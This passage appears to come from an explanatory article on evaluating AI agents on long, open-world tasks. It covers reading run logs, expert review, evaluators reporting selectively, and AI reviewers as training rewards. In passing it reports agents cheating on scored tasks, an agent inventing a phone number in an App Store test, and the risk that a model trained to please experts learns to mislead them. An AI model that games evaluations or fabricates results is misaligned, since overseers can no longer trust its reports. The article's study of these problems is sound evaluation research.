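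Logs matter for automatically scored tasks too, because they show which runs involved cheating. Discarding those runs doesn't always help. When METR (2026) did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, several informative long tasks had no data left, and the estimated length of task the model could complete was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### How hard is it to game an expert's judgment?

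Expert review of unpublished, one-off tasks has advantages over a public benchmark or a rubric. A developer can't train a model on an unpublished question, a one-off task gives an agent no earlier scores to learn from, and the reviewers don't score against a fixed list that an agent could target. Experts with days to review the work should also be harder to persuade than the programming students who had ten minutes to check a program. But nobody has tested whether a model trained to please such experts could learn to mislead them.

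Reading the logs makes shortcuts harder to hide, but the logs of a long project can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, more than anyone can read. The researchers in the App Store test knew the task well and still overlooked the invented phone number at first.

The people who run an evaluation can also game it. Several of the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues survey came from companies that sell AI models or tools. Such a company could try ten ambitious projects and describe only the most impressive one. Announcing each project in advance and publishing every attempt would prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues plan to publicize their own tests beforehand and recommend that evaluators release their logs and report how much human help an agent received.

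This kind of review takes too long to use as a training reward. If an expert spent one working day on each of the 320,000 answers in a single pass of the medical training run, that pass would require nearly 1,300 years of work.

An AI reviewer could supply scores quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could drive rapid progress in automated research. The AI reviewer in their study kept rejecting the two papers it was given, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. It was also too generous, mostly giving weak rejections to papers that the experts rejected outright. Newsroom America reports that in METR's recent tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training against such a reviewer would bring back the problems of AI judges.

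Experts can check an AI reviewer on a sample of papers, but they need new questions to do it. The human team's personality paper is now public, so an agent with web access could look up its findings.
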